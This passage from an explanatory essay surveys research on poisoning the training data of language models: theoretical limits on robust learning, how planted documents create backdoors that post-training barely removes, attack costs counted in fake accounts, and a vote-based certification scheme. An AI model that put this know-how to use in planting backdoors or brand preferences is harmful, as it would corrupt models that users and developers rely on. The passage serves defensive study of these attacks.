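**Training and averaging.** The simplest support for this premise is that some learning problems amount to finding an average, so a method that solves every learning problem securely must also average securely. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) proved a more general equivalence for participants who learn from each other's data. But language modelling may be easier than the hardest learning problem, and an attacker who writes posts has less control than one who sends updates directly.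 The 2022 paper cites a proof that planted data can do as much harm as malicious updates, but the proof covers only simpler models, under assumptions that large neural networks don't meet.

The theorem is correct, but the unavoidable error it describes can seem larger than it is. El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and a model has a trillion parameters, the squared error cannot be guaranteed to be below a million, which corresponds to a distance of 1,000. But the calculation assumes that users' vectors can be a million units long, so the error is only a thousandth of that length, the same as the share of malicious users. Whether such an error matters depends on its direction. It might be harmless if spread over all the parameters, but an attacker would try to concentrate it where it changes one particular answer.

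### Do worst-case limits describe real attacks?

No one seems to have published a direct reply to the impossibility argument. The closest is *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2022 paper. They write that existing guarantees are "extremely conservative, and often refuted by empirical observations". Earlier theory could not explain one of their experiments, in which a robust method succeeded with seven honest participants and three malicious ones, although each honest participant held a single, different data point.

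Their own theory describes differences among honest contributors with two numbers. *G* measures the disagreement that remains even when the model fits the honest data as well as possible, and *B* measures how quickly disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. For a class of simple learning problems, they prove that a method can guarantee a limited error only if

f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

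and that the guaranteed error cannot be lower than

f × G² / (8μ × (n − (2 + B²) × f))

where *n* is the number of contributors and μ describes the shape of the learning problem. If *B*² is 0, guarantees are possible until half of the contributors are fake. If *B*² is 2, they stop at a quarter, and with 20% fakes the minimum error is already three times as high. Allouah and colleagues also show that a robust form of ordinary training comes close to this limit. Their results make the outlook better when fakes are few and contributors agree, but worse when contributors differ a lot.

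These limits depend on the share of fake contributors, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the success of a simple backdoor depends on the number of planted documents. If 13 accounts among 10 million plant 250 documents, the theorem allows an error of almost zero, but ordinary training may still learn the backdoor because its error can be far above the theoretical limit.

### Can post-training repair the harm?

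El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that fine-tuning on more reliable data reduces harm but guarantees little, because a model that behaves well in most situations may still behave badly when asked an unexpected question. The experiments described earlier support this, since post-training removed much of a planted brand preference but barely weakened some backdoors. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were generally more susceptible to poisoned data, though the Gemma-2 models showed the opposite trend. It also cites work in which safety training was less effective at removing planted behaviour from larger models.

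Post-training often relies on people's ratings, which fake accounts can corrupt too. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore call for certified data providers, proof of personhood and secure public collections of human judgements. Tertulino and colleagues' results support combining such checks with robust training. When their system admitted only licensed hospitals but averaged their updates, two dishonest ones ruined the model in two of three runs. When it used the median instead, the score stayed at 0.89.

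### Guarantees for language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, offer a mathematical guarantee for language models. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote on the answer. A poisoned example can affect only the model that trained on it. If the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, changing *k* examples cannot change the result as long as

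V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

With 400 votes against 60, for instance, the answer is safe against any 169 changes.

Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of AI agents using software tools among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each copy on its share. For the typical test question, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the models choose a different tool. The models picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one graphics processor, though developers could shorten this by running the copies in parallel.

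The guarantee is measured in examples, but a developer could measure it in accounts by putting everything from one account in the same part. At the earlier price of $1.29 each, 249 accounts would cost about $320. An attack of that size might still fail, because the guarantee assumes that one bad example completely controls a model, and real attacks are weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of a set of human preferences to promote chosen subjects, including Tesla and Starbucks. In the most successful case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on a vote of 20 models.

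Pretraining would be much harder to protect this way. Splitting 10 trillion tokens into 500 parts leaves 20 billion for each model, enough for only 1 billion parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Ghitu and Wicker avoided this problem by starting every copy from the same pretrained model. Their guarantee therefore covers only the fine-tuning data, and a backdoor planted during pretraining could be present in all 500 copies.
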